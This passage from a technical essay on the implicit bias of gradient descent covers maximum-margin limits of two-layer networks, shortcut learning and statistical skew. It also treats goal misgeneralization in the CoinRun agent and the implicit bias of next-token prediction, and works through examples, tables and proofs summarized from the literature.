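Suppose the positive inputs are (2, 0) and (1, 1) and the only negative input is (−1, 0). The inner products are 2 within the positive class and −2 and −1 between classes, so the condition holds. The signed examples are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the shortest vector in their hull is (1, 0). The linear maximum margin classifier therefore uses only the first coordinate. For the network, p₊ is (1, 1) and p₋ is (−1, 0), so

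f(x) = relu((x₁ + x₂)/2) − relu(−x₁).

| Input | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), positive in training | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1), positive in training | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), negative in training | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 4) | −1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0 |

Both models fit the training data, but the linear model labels (−1, 4) negative and the network labels it positive. The network's output is the difference of two relu terms, which has the same sign as the difference of their inputs unless both terms are zero. Wherever its output is nonzero, the network therefore gives the same label as a linear classifier with weights (1.5, 0.5). In a wedge of directions that includes (1, −2), both terms are zero, so the network assigns no label.

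Training reaches this solution by aligning the neurons before the outputs grow, which small enough starting weights give them time to do. At first all outputs are close to zero, so every example has nearly the same coefficient in the gradient, and neurons turn while their weights stay small. In the worked case, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns toward the sum of the positive inputs, (3, 1), unless it becomes inactive on every example. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight turns toward (−1, 0) or becomes inactive. This phase lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the starting weights.

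After that, each active neuron responds to only one class, and training splits into two separate linear problems. The positive neurons slowly turn from (3, 1) to (1, 1), as the theory of separable data predicts.

The proof also requires each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to start with equal length. At least one neuron per class must have the right outgoing sign and be active on some example of that class, and no neuron may point exactly at the average of the wrong class. Random initialization very likely meets these last two requirements. Under similar assumptions, Wang and Pilanci (2021) prove in *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation* that the limit is a global optimum of the margin problem, so the failure that Vardi and colleagues found does not occur here.

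#### What this means for shortcuts

A predictable outcome can still be a bad one, as the code classifier shows. If all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, the data are orthogonally separable, and the network's formula reduces to the linear maximum margin classifier. The network then mislabels English code whenever the scale b of the shortcut, language, is larger than the scale a of the intended feature.

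English code, added as a counterexample, has an inner product of a² − b² with Spanish code. This is negative when the shortcut is the larger feature, which is when a counterexample is most needed. Orthogonal separability then fails, so the theorem does not apply.

The theorem still applies when a is larger, but the network then differs from a linear model. Let a = 2 and b = 1, and suppose the training set contains Spanish code, English code and English prose, but no Spanish prose. The linear maximum margin classifier ignores language. In the network, the counterexample (English code) corrects only the neurons for code, where p₊ is (2, 0). The neurons for prose still have p₋ = (−2, −1), so language keeps some influence. Where its output is nonzero, the network labels inputs like a linear classifier with weights (0.9, 0.2). In this setting, each class needs its own counterexamples to remove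 the influence of language.

#### Collapse of the hidden representation

Min and colleagues use the theorem to explain neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network's last hidden layer to represent all the examples of a class in nearly the same way. In the limiting network, the hidden representations of one class all lie along a single direction, so they can differ only in length. The directions for different classes are at right angles.

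One test used MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, which approximately satisfy orthogonal separability after the average image is subtracted. Reconstructing the raw images from three principal components left a relative error of about 61%, compared with about 0.2% for the trained network's hidden representations.

With more than two classes, their proof needs extra assumptions about the starting weights and a stricter condition on the data. With three classes and inputs of equal length, that condition requires any two inputs in the same class to be within about 35 degrees of each other. They believe the stricter condition is an artifact of the proof.

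### Mirror images

A linear model without an offset treats an input x with label +1 and its mirror image −x with label −1 as the same signed example, but a network can treat them differently. In the worked case, adding the mirror image of every example, with its label flipped, changes neither the set of signed examples nor the linear classifier. The positive inputs are now (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), so p₊ becomes (1, 0), while p₋ is still (−1, 0). The network becomes relu(x₁) − relu(−x₁), which equals x₁, and its output at (−1, 4) changes from positive to negative. The hull of the signed examples is therefore not enough to predict what a network learns, even when the data are orthogonally separable.

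*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for symmetric data, in which every input appears together with its mirror image. The data must be linearly separable but need not be orthogonally separable. The neurons are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. In any network with at least two such neurons, gradient flow from small starting weights leads to the linear maximum margin classifier.

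The best network is linear because any network can be made linear without reducing its normalized margin on symmetric data. The construction replaces each neuron with a pair, one with weights w and v and the other with −w and −v, scaled to keep the total length of the weights the same. If the leaky ReLU has slope c for negative inputs, the pair's combined output is proportional to (1 + c)w·x, which is linear in x.

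It is harder to show that training finds this network, because symmetric data can also have first-order points with a smaller margin. With small starting weights, training avoids these points because the neurons line up early along two opposite directions, and the network then behaves like a two-neuron network.

The result is fragile. Lyu and colleagues show that adding just three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier, even though a nonlinear network would have a larger margin on the new dataset. In this case, the preference for simple functions early in training outweighs margin maximization.

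### Nearly orthogonal inputs

In 2022, Frei, Vardi and coauthors studied leaky ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data. Their condition resembles the one Lai and colleagues used for regression. It roughly requires the inputs' squared lengths to be well above n times the largest inner product between different inputs, where n is the number of examples, and it does not depend on the labels. If training changes only the vectors w and leaves the outgoing weights fixed, the decision boundary is linear in the limit.

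This follows from the first-order conditions, which make each neuron's weight vector w a combination of the training inputs. If the coefficients are similar in size, then in w·x, for any training input x, the term from x itself outweighs all the other terms combined. So every neuron with a positive outgoing weight has a positive input on the positive examples and a negative input on the negative ones. These neurons all satisfy the same equation, so they share a weight vector, p. The neurons with negative outgoing weights share another vector, q. If the two groups are equally large, the output is proportional to the leaky ReLU of p·x minus the leaky ReLU of q·x. Because the leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, the output has the same sign as (p − q)·x.

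This argument applies to every first-order point, so the starting weights need not be small. However, the condition on the inputs is very demanding. For independent random inputs, the number of dimensions must be well above n². A thousand examples would need more than a million dimensions, compared with about 13,800 for every example to be a support vector of a linear model.

### Stable training and data that are easy to split

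The results so far identify the limit for special datasets. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) consider a wider range of data and ask only whether gradient descent can settle on a network that merely memorizes the training set. They study two-layer ReLU networks with offsets, trained with the squared loss.

The answer depends on the step size. Gradient descent with step size η is unstable wherever the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, exceeds 2/η. The regression example with input (2, 1) has a sharpness of 5, so step sizes above 0.4 made the error grow. In neural networks, sharpness typically rises during training to about 2/η and then stays near that value, which is called the edge of stability. Liang and colleagues consider every network whose sharpness is at most 2/η, whether or not training has converged.

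Stability limits the size of the neurons, but not equally. Each neuron contributes |v| × |w| × g to a total that cannot exceed

1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)√(2 × loss),

where R bounds the length of the inputs. With a step size of 0.4 and zero loss, the limit is 2. The factor g is proportional to the square of the fraction of examples on which the neuron is active. It also grows with how far those examples lie beyond the neuron's threshold. If the corresponding value for the inactive side is smaller, g takes that value instead. A neuron that is active on half the data therefore uses up much of the limit, while one that is active on a single example out of a thousand has a squared fraction of only one millionth. Large weights on such a specialized neuron hardly affect stability.

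A network can memorize its training data with low sharpness if single neurons can cut off small groups of examples. On a sphere, a flat cut can separate any point from all the others. Liang and colleagues prove that for any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any labels of size at most D, even pure noise, some network with at most n neurons fits every label with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For a thousand examples with labels ±1, this bound is 1.003, which is low enough for gradient descent to be stable at any step size up to about 1.99.

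Examples deep inside a cloud of data are harder to isolate. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on either side of any flat cut through it. A neuron that bends the network's output at a point of depth 0.2 has at least 20% of the data on each side of its threshold, so stability limits its weights. To fit examples in that region, the network has to rely on patterns that many of them share.

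Data close to a few low-dimensional surfaces are also hard to split, because a flat cut meets a line in only one point, no matter how many dimensions the space has. For a mixture of m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues prove that with n training examples, the gap between training and test error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to constants and logarithms. The exponent does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. The guarantee is still weak, because even for lines (m = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples.

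Their experiments show a much larger difference. They trained the same kind of network on two sets of 50-dimensional inputs, with noise of variance 1 added to the labels, and measured its squared error against the noise-free labels.

| Inputs | Error against noise-free labels | Typical neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a sphere | 1.02 | active on less than 10% of examples |
| On 20 lines | 0.07 | often active on 10–40% of examples |

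The network memorized almost all the noise when the data lay on the sphere, but ignored most of it when the data lay on the lines. The theorem for the sphere shows only that stable memorizing networks exist, so the experiment is needed as evidence that gradient descent finds them.

This account does not carry over directly to classification. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that a network trained with the logistic loss can fit arbitrary labels with sharpness arbitrarily close to zero, because the curvature of the loss approaches zero as outputs grow. In their example with n evenly spaced inputs on a line and outputs of size γ, the sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For a thousand examples and outputs of size 30, this expression is about 0.000003. Earlier work had shown that stable networks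 with one-dimensional inputs cannot overfit in this way under the squared loss.

Qiao and Wang find that stability helps where the model remains uncertain. If a network already generalizes to some extent, low sharpness gives a nearly optimal error bound in the region between its outermost uncertain predictions. Limits on the size of the weights also prevent overfitting. So for a classifier trained with the logistic loss, the geometry of the inputs can limit memorization while the outputs are moderate, but stability alone does not prevent it later.

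### How far natural data meet these conditions

Checking orthogonal separability requires only a table of inner products, but natural data rarely satisfy the condition. Raw images fail because pixel values are never negative, so the inner products between images are never negative either. Subtracting the average image helps when there are few classes, as with the three MNIST digits. But with K classes, inputs from different classes cannot all have cosines below −1/(K − 1). This bound is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand, so even a slight resemblance between two images of different classes can break the condition. A single mislabeled near-copy of another example also breaks it.

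Near orthogonality is even less realistic for large datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, but by the estimate for random inputs, that many images would need billions of dimensions to be nearly orthogonal. Even that would not be enough if the inputs share features, as examples of the same class normally do. Symmetry is easy to create by adding a negated copy of each input with the opposite label, but this makes sense only if the true rule is linear. In a dataset of cat and dog photographs, for example, it would label the negative of a cat photograph as a dog.

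Many modern architectures also differ from the networks in the theorems because they have skip connections and are not homogeneous. Vardi describes their implicit bias as not well understood. Training can still reach the predicted solution when a sufficient condition fails, and the approximate collapse on MNIST suggests that some predictions hold under small violations. But the three points that break the result for symmetric data show that this is not true in general.

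How easily neurons can split the data is a matter of degree, which makes it better suited to describing natural datasets. Liang and colleagues compared MNIST images with random normal inputs, using 30,000 examples and the same function to generate the labels. The network quickly fitted the noise on the random inputs but resisted overfitting on MNIST for tens of thousands of steps. Its errors on MNIST were larger for images of low depth. Liang and colleagues do not yet have a measure of splittability that works for arbitrary structured data, and their theory covers only two layers.

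Even with a good measure of how hard the data are to split, we could not predict whether the network would learn the intended feature or a shortcut. Data that are hard to split push the network toward patterns that many examples share, and these can include a shortcut present in most of the training set. The network could still easily memorize rare counterexamples to the shortcut at the edge of the data, using specialized neurons.

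## What is learned before the limit is reached

With the logistic loss, the weights approach their final direction so slowly that training usually stops well before they reach it. The model can then still rely on a shortcut that it would eventually drop, even if it already fits almost all of its training data.

In a linear model without memorization features, one counterexample among a million texts was enough to remove the shortcut in the limit. Before the limit, the frequency of counterexamples still matters because it determines how long the removal takes. A well-known illustration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training reinforces those that lead to reward.

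### The coin task

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. Only the coin gave a reward, but going right and going to the coin were equally good ways to get it. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

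An agent that always runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so raw success rates are misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test by making the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

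Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. The larger this share, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels brought a large improvement. Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

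Mild variety in the training data is not always enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

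Shah and colleagues give an example in which the training data contained the relevant cases, but too few of them. Their agent earned rewards for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could collect shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, after it had destroyed all the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included monster-free periods, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

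### How long the agent goes right

A linear model of the coin task shows how the share of moved coins affects the outcome. Each game state is a training example, labeled +1 if the agent should go right and −1 if it should go left. The input has two features. The first, with weight u, is the coin's direction, which is +α if the coin is to the right and −α if it is to the left. The second, with weight v, is a constant β. The agent goes right when the output is positive, so a positive v pushes it right wherever the coin is.

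Suppose the coin is on the left in a fraction ε of the training states. A fraction 1 − ε of the signed examples are then (α, β), and the rest are (α, −β). This is the same geometry as in the code classifier without memorization features, so for any ε above zero, the agent always follows the coin in the limit. If the coin is always on the right (ε = 0), the limiting weights are proportional to (α, β), and the agent moves away from a coin on its left whenever β is larger than α.

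The path to the limit is easiest to follow with the exponential loss:

L = (1 − ε)e^(−(αu + βv)) + εe^(−(αu − βv)).

The first term is the total loss on states with the coin on the right, and the second is the total loss on states with the coin on the left. Raising u lowers both terms, so u keeps growing. Raising v lowers the first term and raises the second, so v stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

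v = ln((1 − ε)/ε) / (2β).

This value does not depend on u. When the coin is on the left, the agent goes toward it only if αu exceeds βv. When αu = βv, the output on these states is zero and the loss on each is e⁰ = 1, so together they contribute ε to the total loss. If v has settled, the other states contribute the same amount. The agent therefore follows the coin only once the total loss falls below 2ε.

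For ε = 0.01 and β = 1, v settles at about 2.3 and the threshold is 0.02. The table follows gradient descent with very small steps from zero weights, with α = 0.5:

| Loss | Pull toward the coin (αu) | Pull to the right (βv) | Net pull toward a coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.36 | −0.98 |
| 0.05 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
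| 0.01 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

At a loss of 0.05, the agent chooses correctly in 99% of the training states but still moves away from every coin on its left.

We can also bound how long this lasts. The slope of the loss with respect to u is α times the loss, so after training time t (the step size times the number of steps), the loss is at most 1/(1 + α²t). It therefore reaches 2ε before t = 1/(2α²ε). In the example this bound is 200, and the agent starts to follow the coin at about t = 170. The wait is roughly ten times longer if moved coins are ten times rarer, and roughly four times longer if the scale of the coin feature is halved.

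Whether the agent goes through this phase depends on the scales. The first step from zero changes αu in proportion to α² and βv in proportion to β²(1 − 2ε). If α² is at least as large as β²(1 − 2ε), the agent follows the coin throughout training. With equal scales, for example, the agent has no "go right" phase, however rare the moved coins are.

The logistic loss behaves similarly, except that v overshoots. While u is still small, v approaches ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is twice its final value, because the model makes little use of the coin, and without the coin the labels conflict. The same calculation gave the weight ln 9 for nine positive labels and one negative. If v adjusts much faster than u, the agent starts to follow the coin when the loss is about 1.2ε.

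The linear model can explain why the share of moved coins matters, but not why 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions determine which states it sees. An agent that always runs right collects many of the moved coins by accident, and training then reinforces running right. A moved coin is therefore weaker evidence against the shortcut than a labeled counterexample.

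### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues used geometric skew to explain failures in the limit, and they call the corresponding effect before the limit statistical skew. Their theorem on statistical skew applies to the same easy tasks, in which the intended features determine the label. To exclude geometric skew, they also assume that these features have the same distribution among the counterexamples as among the majority examples. Training starts from zero and uses the exponential loss with infinitesimally small steps.

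Under these assumptions, the shortcut's contribution to the output, divided by that of the intended features, is at most a constant times

ln((1 − ε)/ε) / ln t

after a long enough training time t. A lower bound also shrinks like 1/ln t and increases as counterexamples become rarer. Both bounds are zero when ε is one half, since the shortcut then says nothing about the label. The proof uses the settling point from the coin calculation: the shortcut's weight can never exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε) divided by twice its scale, while the outputs from the intended features grow like ln t.

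The earlier results on separable data already gave a rate of 1/ln t, but they did not show how the rate depends on the strength of the correlation. For two features of scale 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations exactly:

u + v = ln(1 + 2(1 − ε)t) and u − v = ln(1 + 2εt).

With 1% counterexamples, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the intended feature's weight is 0.66 at t = 100, 0.30 at t = 10,000 and 0.19 at t = 1,000,000. With 40% counterexamples, the ratio is 0.04 at t = 100.

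Since u − v is always positive here, the classifier gets the counterexamples right throughout training. Statistical skew alone makes the model rely on the shortcut more than it would in the limit. This leads to errors if the shortcut had the larger scale in training, as in the coin example, or becomes stronger in testing.

Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. In a second dataset, they duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplication does not change the geometry, so any difference between networks trained on the two datasets must come from frequency. The network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both on MNIST digits, where the shortcut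 was an extra channel with every pixel on or off, and on CIFAR10 images, where it was a colored line.

These results also help explain why reweighting can work even though it has no effect on the limit for separable data. If the counterexamples get enough weight to match the majority's total, ε is effectively one half. In the linear coin task, v then stays at zero and the agent follows the coin throughout training.

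### An open problem for small networks

Researchers cannot yet solve even a one-dimensional version of the coin task for a neural network. In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) considers a two-layer network trained with gradient descent on the logistic loss to imitate optimal play, with the coin's position random in a share ε of the episodes. After training, the network faces a state in which going right and going to the coin require different moves. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the network goes right, as a function of ε, the number of neurons and the way the input encodes the game.

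Levine notes that for linear policies a theorem gives the answer, which depends on the encoding and not on the starting weights. In the linear coin task, for example, α and β alone decide what happens when ε is zero. Standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer if their assumptions about convergence hold. For networks of finite width, Levine listed the problem as open in September 2026 for every value of ε, including zero, and for as few as two neurons.

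A simplified case shows how starting weights can matter. Suppose ε is zero and the only training input is (α, β), with label +1. The network has two ReLU neurons. The first starts active on this input and has a positive outgoing weight, so training turns it toward (α, β). The second starts inactive, so it has no gradient and never changes. Moving the coin to the left changes the input to (−α, β), whose inner product with (α, β) is β² − α².

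If β is larger, the first neuron is active and the agent goes right, as a linear policy would. If α is larger, a linear policy would go to the coin, but the network's first neuron is inactive once it has grown enough, so the action depends on the second neuron. If the second neuron is active on the new input, the agent goes right or left according to the sign of that neuron's outgoing weight. That weight was random at the start, and training never adjusted it. A general solution would also have to handle many training inputs that act on the same neurons.

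### Simple features and available features

In linear models, a feature's scale and frequency determine how fast it gains weight. In neural networks, its simplicity also matters. Research from 2020 established that networks often rely on features with a linear relation to the label rather than features that need a nonlinear transformation, a tendency known as simplicity bias. One of the best-known accounts is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Harshay Shah and coauthors. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, this line of work typically assumed that the shortcut and the intended feature both predict the label perfectly, and that the shortcut is simpler to learn.

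A second 2020 study, by Hermann and Lampinen, found that networks sometimes still preferred a simpler feature, one linearly related to the label, when a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive. When two image features were equally predictive, networks typically favored the one that was easier to decode linearly from the untrained network.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues later distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two. They generated datasets with two noisy features, each embedded along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature agreed no more often than that but had a larger scale.

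Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable in this setting, because two noisy features together predict the label better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier did. This difference, which they call the shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1. Networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive. They could even prefer the less predictive feature if its scale was large enough. In one example the bias was 0.53. The bias also increased with network depth.

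The same thing happened with images. In each image, one feature set the color of a circle and the other set the color of a square, and enlarging a shape made its feature more available. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape's color even when it was the less reliable guide to the label. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, so this bias may be one reason image classifiers rely on backgrounds.

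Linear models were almost unbiased in these experiments, while a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. In the coin task, however, a linear model prefers the feature with the larger scale. The results differ because, in the datasets of Hermann and colleagues, both features are noisy and the classes overlap. No linear model can fit every label, so the loss has its minimum at finite weights. Doubling a feature's scale then halves its best weight and leaves every output unchanged. Scale can therefore affect a linear model only if training stops before the minimum.

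They also analyze wide two-layer networks theoretically, using kernels to approximate them, and find the bias in ReLU networks but not in linear ones. They assume that the features vary little within each class and replace the ReLU kernel with a polynomial, so the analysis supports the experiments but does not match their conditions exactly.

The same preference may appear in reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. Color and shape had both predicted the reward perfectly in training, but the agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. Color may have been easier to extract from the pixels, though the experiment did not test this.

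### A linear shortcut against an XOR signal

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a theorem about simplicity bias in ordinary training. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two coordinates, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither coordinate is correlated with the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label in all but a fraction ε of the examples, called the counterexamples. The remaining coordinates are random noise.

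The model is a two-layer ReLU network, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once with the logistic loss. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR:

½(relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(−x₁ − x₂)).

The first two terms respond when the coordinates differ, and the last two when they are equal. Every training step uses a new batch of examples, and no example is repeated, so the network cannot memorize the counterexamples the way the maximum margin classifiers did.

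#### Three phases of training

At the start, each neuron has a random direction, so any one coordinate accounts for only about 1/√d of its length. Training then goes through three phases, with step size η:

1. In a very short first phase, lasting about √(log d)/(√d η) steps, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's outgoing weight.
2. Over the next (log log d)/η steps or so, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals the shortcut on almost every input.
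3. During the rest of training, which is by far the longest phase, the shortcut weights grow more and more slowly, and the weights for the XOR signal remain small.

The shortcut dominates the second phase because its correlation with the label pushes a neuron's shortcut weight in the right direction even from zero. A neuron learns the XOR signal only in proportion to how strongly it already responds to the relevant combination, x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂, and that response is tiny at first. Both weights then grow multiplicatively at similar rates, but the constant push behind the shortcut is larger by a factor of about √d.

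In the third phase, the shortcut begins to hold back the signal. Let γ be the average size of the network's output, which is positive on majority examples after multiplying by the label and negative on counterexamples. Each step changes a shortcut weight by roughly η times the weight times

1 − ε − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)).

As γ grows, the network fits the majority examples better, so they contribute less to the gradient. This slows the shortcut's growth, but it also removes most of the gradient for learning XOR. The signal's growth rate contains a factor e^(−γ), so this rate falls exponentially as the shortcut strengthens. The counterexamples still have a large loss, but they are too rare to compensate.

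#### The theorem and its condition on counterexamples

Glasgow had shown that, without a shortcut in the inputs, such a network learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this many examples is not enough when the shortcut is present. When d is large, a network trained for about (log d)/η steps, or slightly fewer if the starting weights are larger, gets almost every majority input right and almost every counterexample wrong. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for some constant C, its accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority inputs and at most d^(−C) on counterexamples.

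The most restrictive assumption is that the share of counterexamples is much smaller than 1/log d, so it must shrink to zero as the dimension grows. Only the third phase of the analysis requires this condition, because the proof relies on the shortcut weights growing until the end of that phase. By then γ is about log log d, so the remaining pull from the majority examples, e^(−γ), is about 1/log d. The shortcut still grows only if this exceeds the pull from the counterexamples, which is about ε. Similarly, in the linear coin task, v stops growing when the two groups pull equally hard.

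The theorem also requires small steps, small starting weights, a width that exceeds a power of log d, and very large batches. The proof relies on inputs with coordinates of ±1 and does not carry over to normally distributed inputs. It covers a two-layer network and data with one signal and one shortcut, whereas real data may contain many of both. The phases did appear in a small simulation with 100 dimensions, 10 neurons and 10% counterexamples.

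#### When counterexamples keep a fixed share

The theorem leaves open what happens if counterexamples remain, say, 10% of the data as the dimension grows. In that case, the shortcut eventually reaches γ = ln((1 − ε)/ε), where its growth stops. In the logistic version of the coin task, the "go right" output moves toward the same value while the coin's weight is still small. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the shortcut can overshoot this value and then shrink, which would weaken its suppression of the signal.

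In the simulations with larger shares of counterexamples, the shortcut weights grew and then declined, and several neurons began to pick up the XOR signal around step 500. With a large enough share, the network eventually classified both groups of examples perfectly, but it retained the shortcut. Its neurons split into two groups, one for the signal and one for the shortcut, and the signal group was larger when counterexamples were more common.

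A simplified calculation for a single neuron suggests how long the switch takes. It starts with the shortcut at its settled value and ignores the effect of the growing signal on the outputs. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

2ε(1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/ε).

If the signal weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut weight after a training time (the step size times the number of steps) of about 18 with 10% counterexamples, 84 with 1% and 571 with 0.1%. As in the linear coin task, this takes longer when counterexamples are rarer, but here making them ten times rarer increases the time less than tenfold. LaBonte and Muthukumar present this as preliminary evidence, since a proof would have to follow many neurons at once.

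The results agree with earlier experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, who found that easier shortcuts delay the learning of the intended feature and that networks retain the shortcut afterward. They also have implications for three remedies. Just Train Twice, a method that briefly trains a first model and treats its mistakes as likely counterexamples, requires training that model at least until the end of the second phase, because its earlier mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut. Balancing the groups raises ε, which slows the shortcut's initial growth. If a network contains separate neurons for the signal and the shortcut, retraining only the last layer on balanced data can work by giving more weight to the signal neurons. This requires the first round of training to last long enough, and include enough counterexamples, for signal neurons to form.

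## What the theory says about language models and fine-tuning

The classifiers discussed so far had two labels, and the theory mostly assumed that each input had one correct label. A language model predicts one of many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the same context (the text so far) can have several correct continuations. Fine-tuning also starts from weights that already encode what the model learned in pretraining, so the starting point matters more than in training from scratch.

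### Several correct next tokens

A language model's last layer receives a vector h that represents the context. Each token v has a weight vector w_v, and its score is w_v·h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(score). Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as the logistic loss when there are only two tokens. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

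If different tokens follow the same context in the training data, the loss cannot approach zero. Its lower bound is the entropy of the data, which the model reaches only if its probabilities equal the observed frequencies. Tokens that never follow a context would need a probability of exactly zero, which softmax can approach only if the weights grow without bound.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives two conditions under which the loss approaches this bound:

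- **Compatibility:** some choice of weights makes the score difference between any two tokens observed after the same context equal to their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies.
- **Separability:** some choice of weights gives equal scores to all tokens observed after a context, and scores at least 1 lower to all tokens never observed after it.

Both conditions hold if the context vectors are linearly independent. When they hold, gradient descent with a small enough step size splits the weights into two parts, whatever the starting point. In the directions that compare tokens observed after the same context, the weights converge to finite values that match the tokens' log-odds. The other part grows without bound, and its direction converges to that of the smallest-norm weights that satisfy the separability condition. Ji and Telgarsky found a similar split for two labels,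 but here a single context can contribute to both parts.

For example, suppose there are two contexts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three tokens. Token A follows the first context three quarters of the time, B follows it one quarter of the time, and C never does. Only C follows the second context.

| Token | Finite part | Growing part, up to scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.55, 0) | (1/3, −1/3) |
| B | (−0.55, 0) | (1/3, −1/3) |
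| C | (0, 0) | (−2/3, 2/3) |

After the first context, A's score exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.10, and C's score keeps falling further behind. On a new context (1, 0.5), a model that started at zero also ends up giving A a probability of 75% and B 25%.

Now suppose that in 1,000 occurrences of the first context, A follows 750 times, B 249 times and C once. Because C has now been observed there, the second context alone determines the growing part, which favors C. The single occurrence of C therefore reverses the limit on the new context (1, 0.5), where the probability of C now tends to one. The reversal takes very long training. If the two contexts are equally common and the weights start at zero, C overtakes A after about 375,000 steps of size 1.

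In a simulation with 50 contexts, 60 dimensions and 10 tokens, Thrampoulidis found that gradient descent, normalized gradient descent and Adam all approached the predicted solution within 10,000 steps. The theorem covers only gradient descent. Adam can stay close to a different margin solution for a long time on two-class data, so one simulation is weak evidence that it generally approaches the same solution as gradient descent.

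### When the context vectors also change

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the context vectors stay fixed and only the last layer is trained. In a language model, training changes these vectors too. The simplest way to guarantee the two conditions also requires the vectors to have at least as many dimensions as there are distinct contexts. A model with 4,096-dimensional context vectors could meet that requirement on 2,000 fine-tuning examples with one-token answers. If each answer had 50 tokens, 2,000 examples would contain up to 100,000 distinct contexts.

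Later work has let the context vectors vary freely. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a 2024 follow-up studied this case and found that the part of the scores that depends only on which tokens can follow a context dominates as training progresses, so the exact frequencies matter relatively less and less.

Published accounts differ on how often contexts have several observed continuations. Thrampoulidis considers it essentially improbable in practice that every context has only one. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) argue in *Structure Before Collapse* that in most training on long contexts, each context does have only one, because a long context almost never occurs twice. Short contexts do recur, so the answer depends on length. When each context has one continuation, the finite part disappears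 and the separability condition becomes the ordinary multiclass one.

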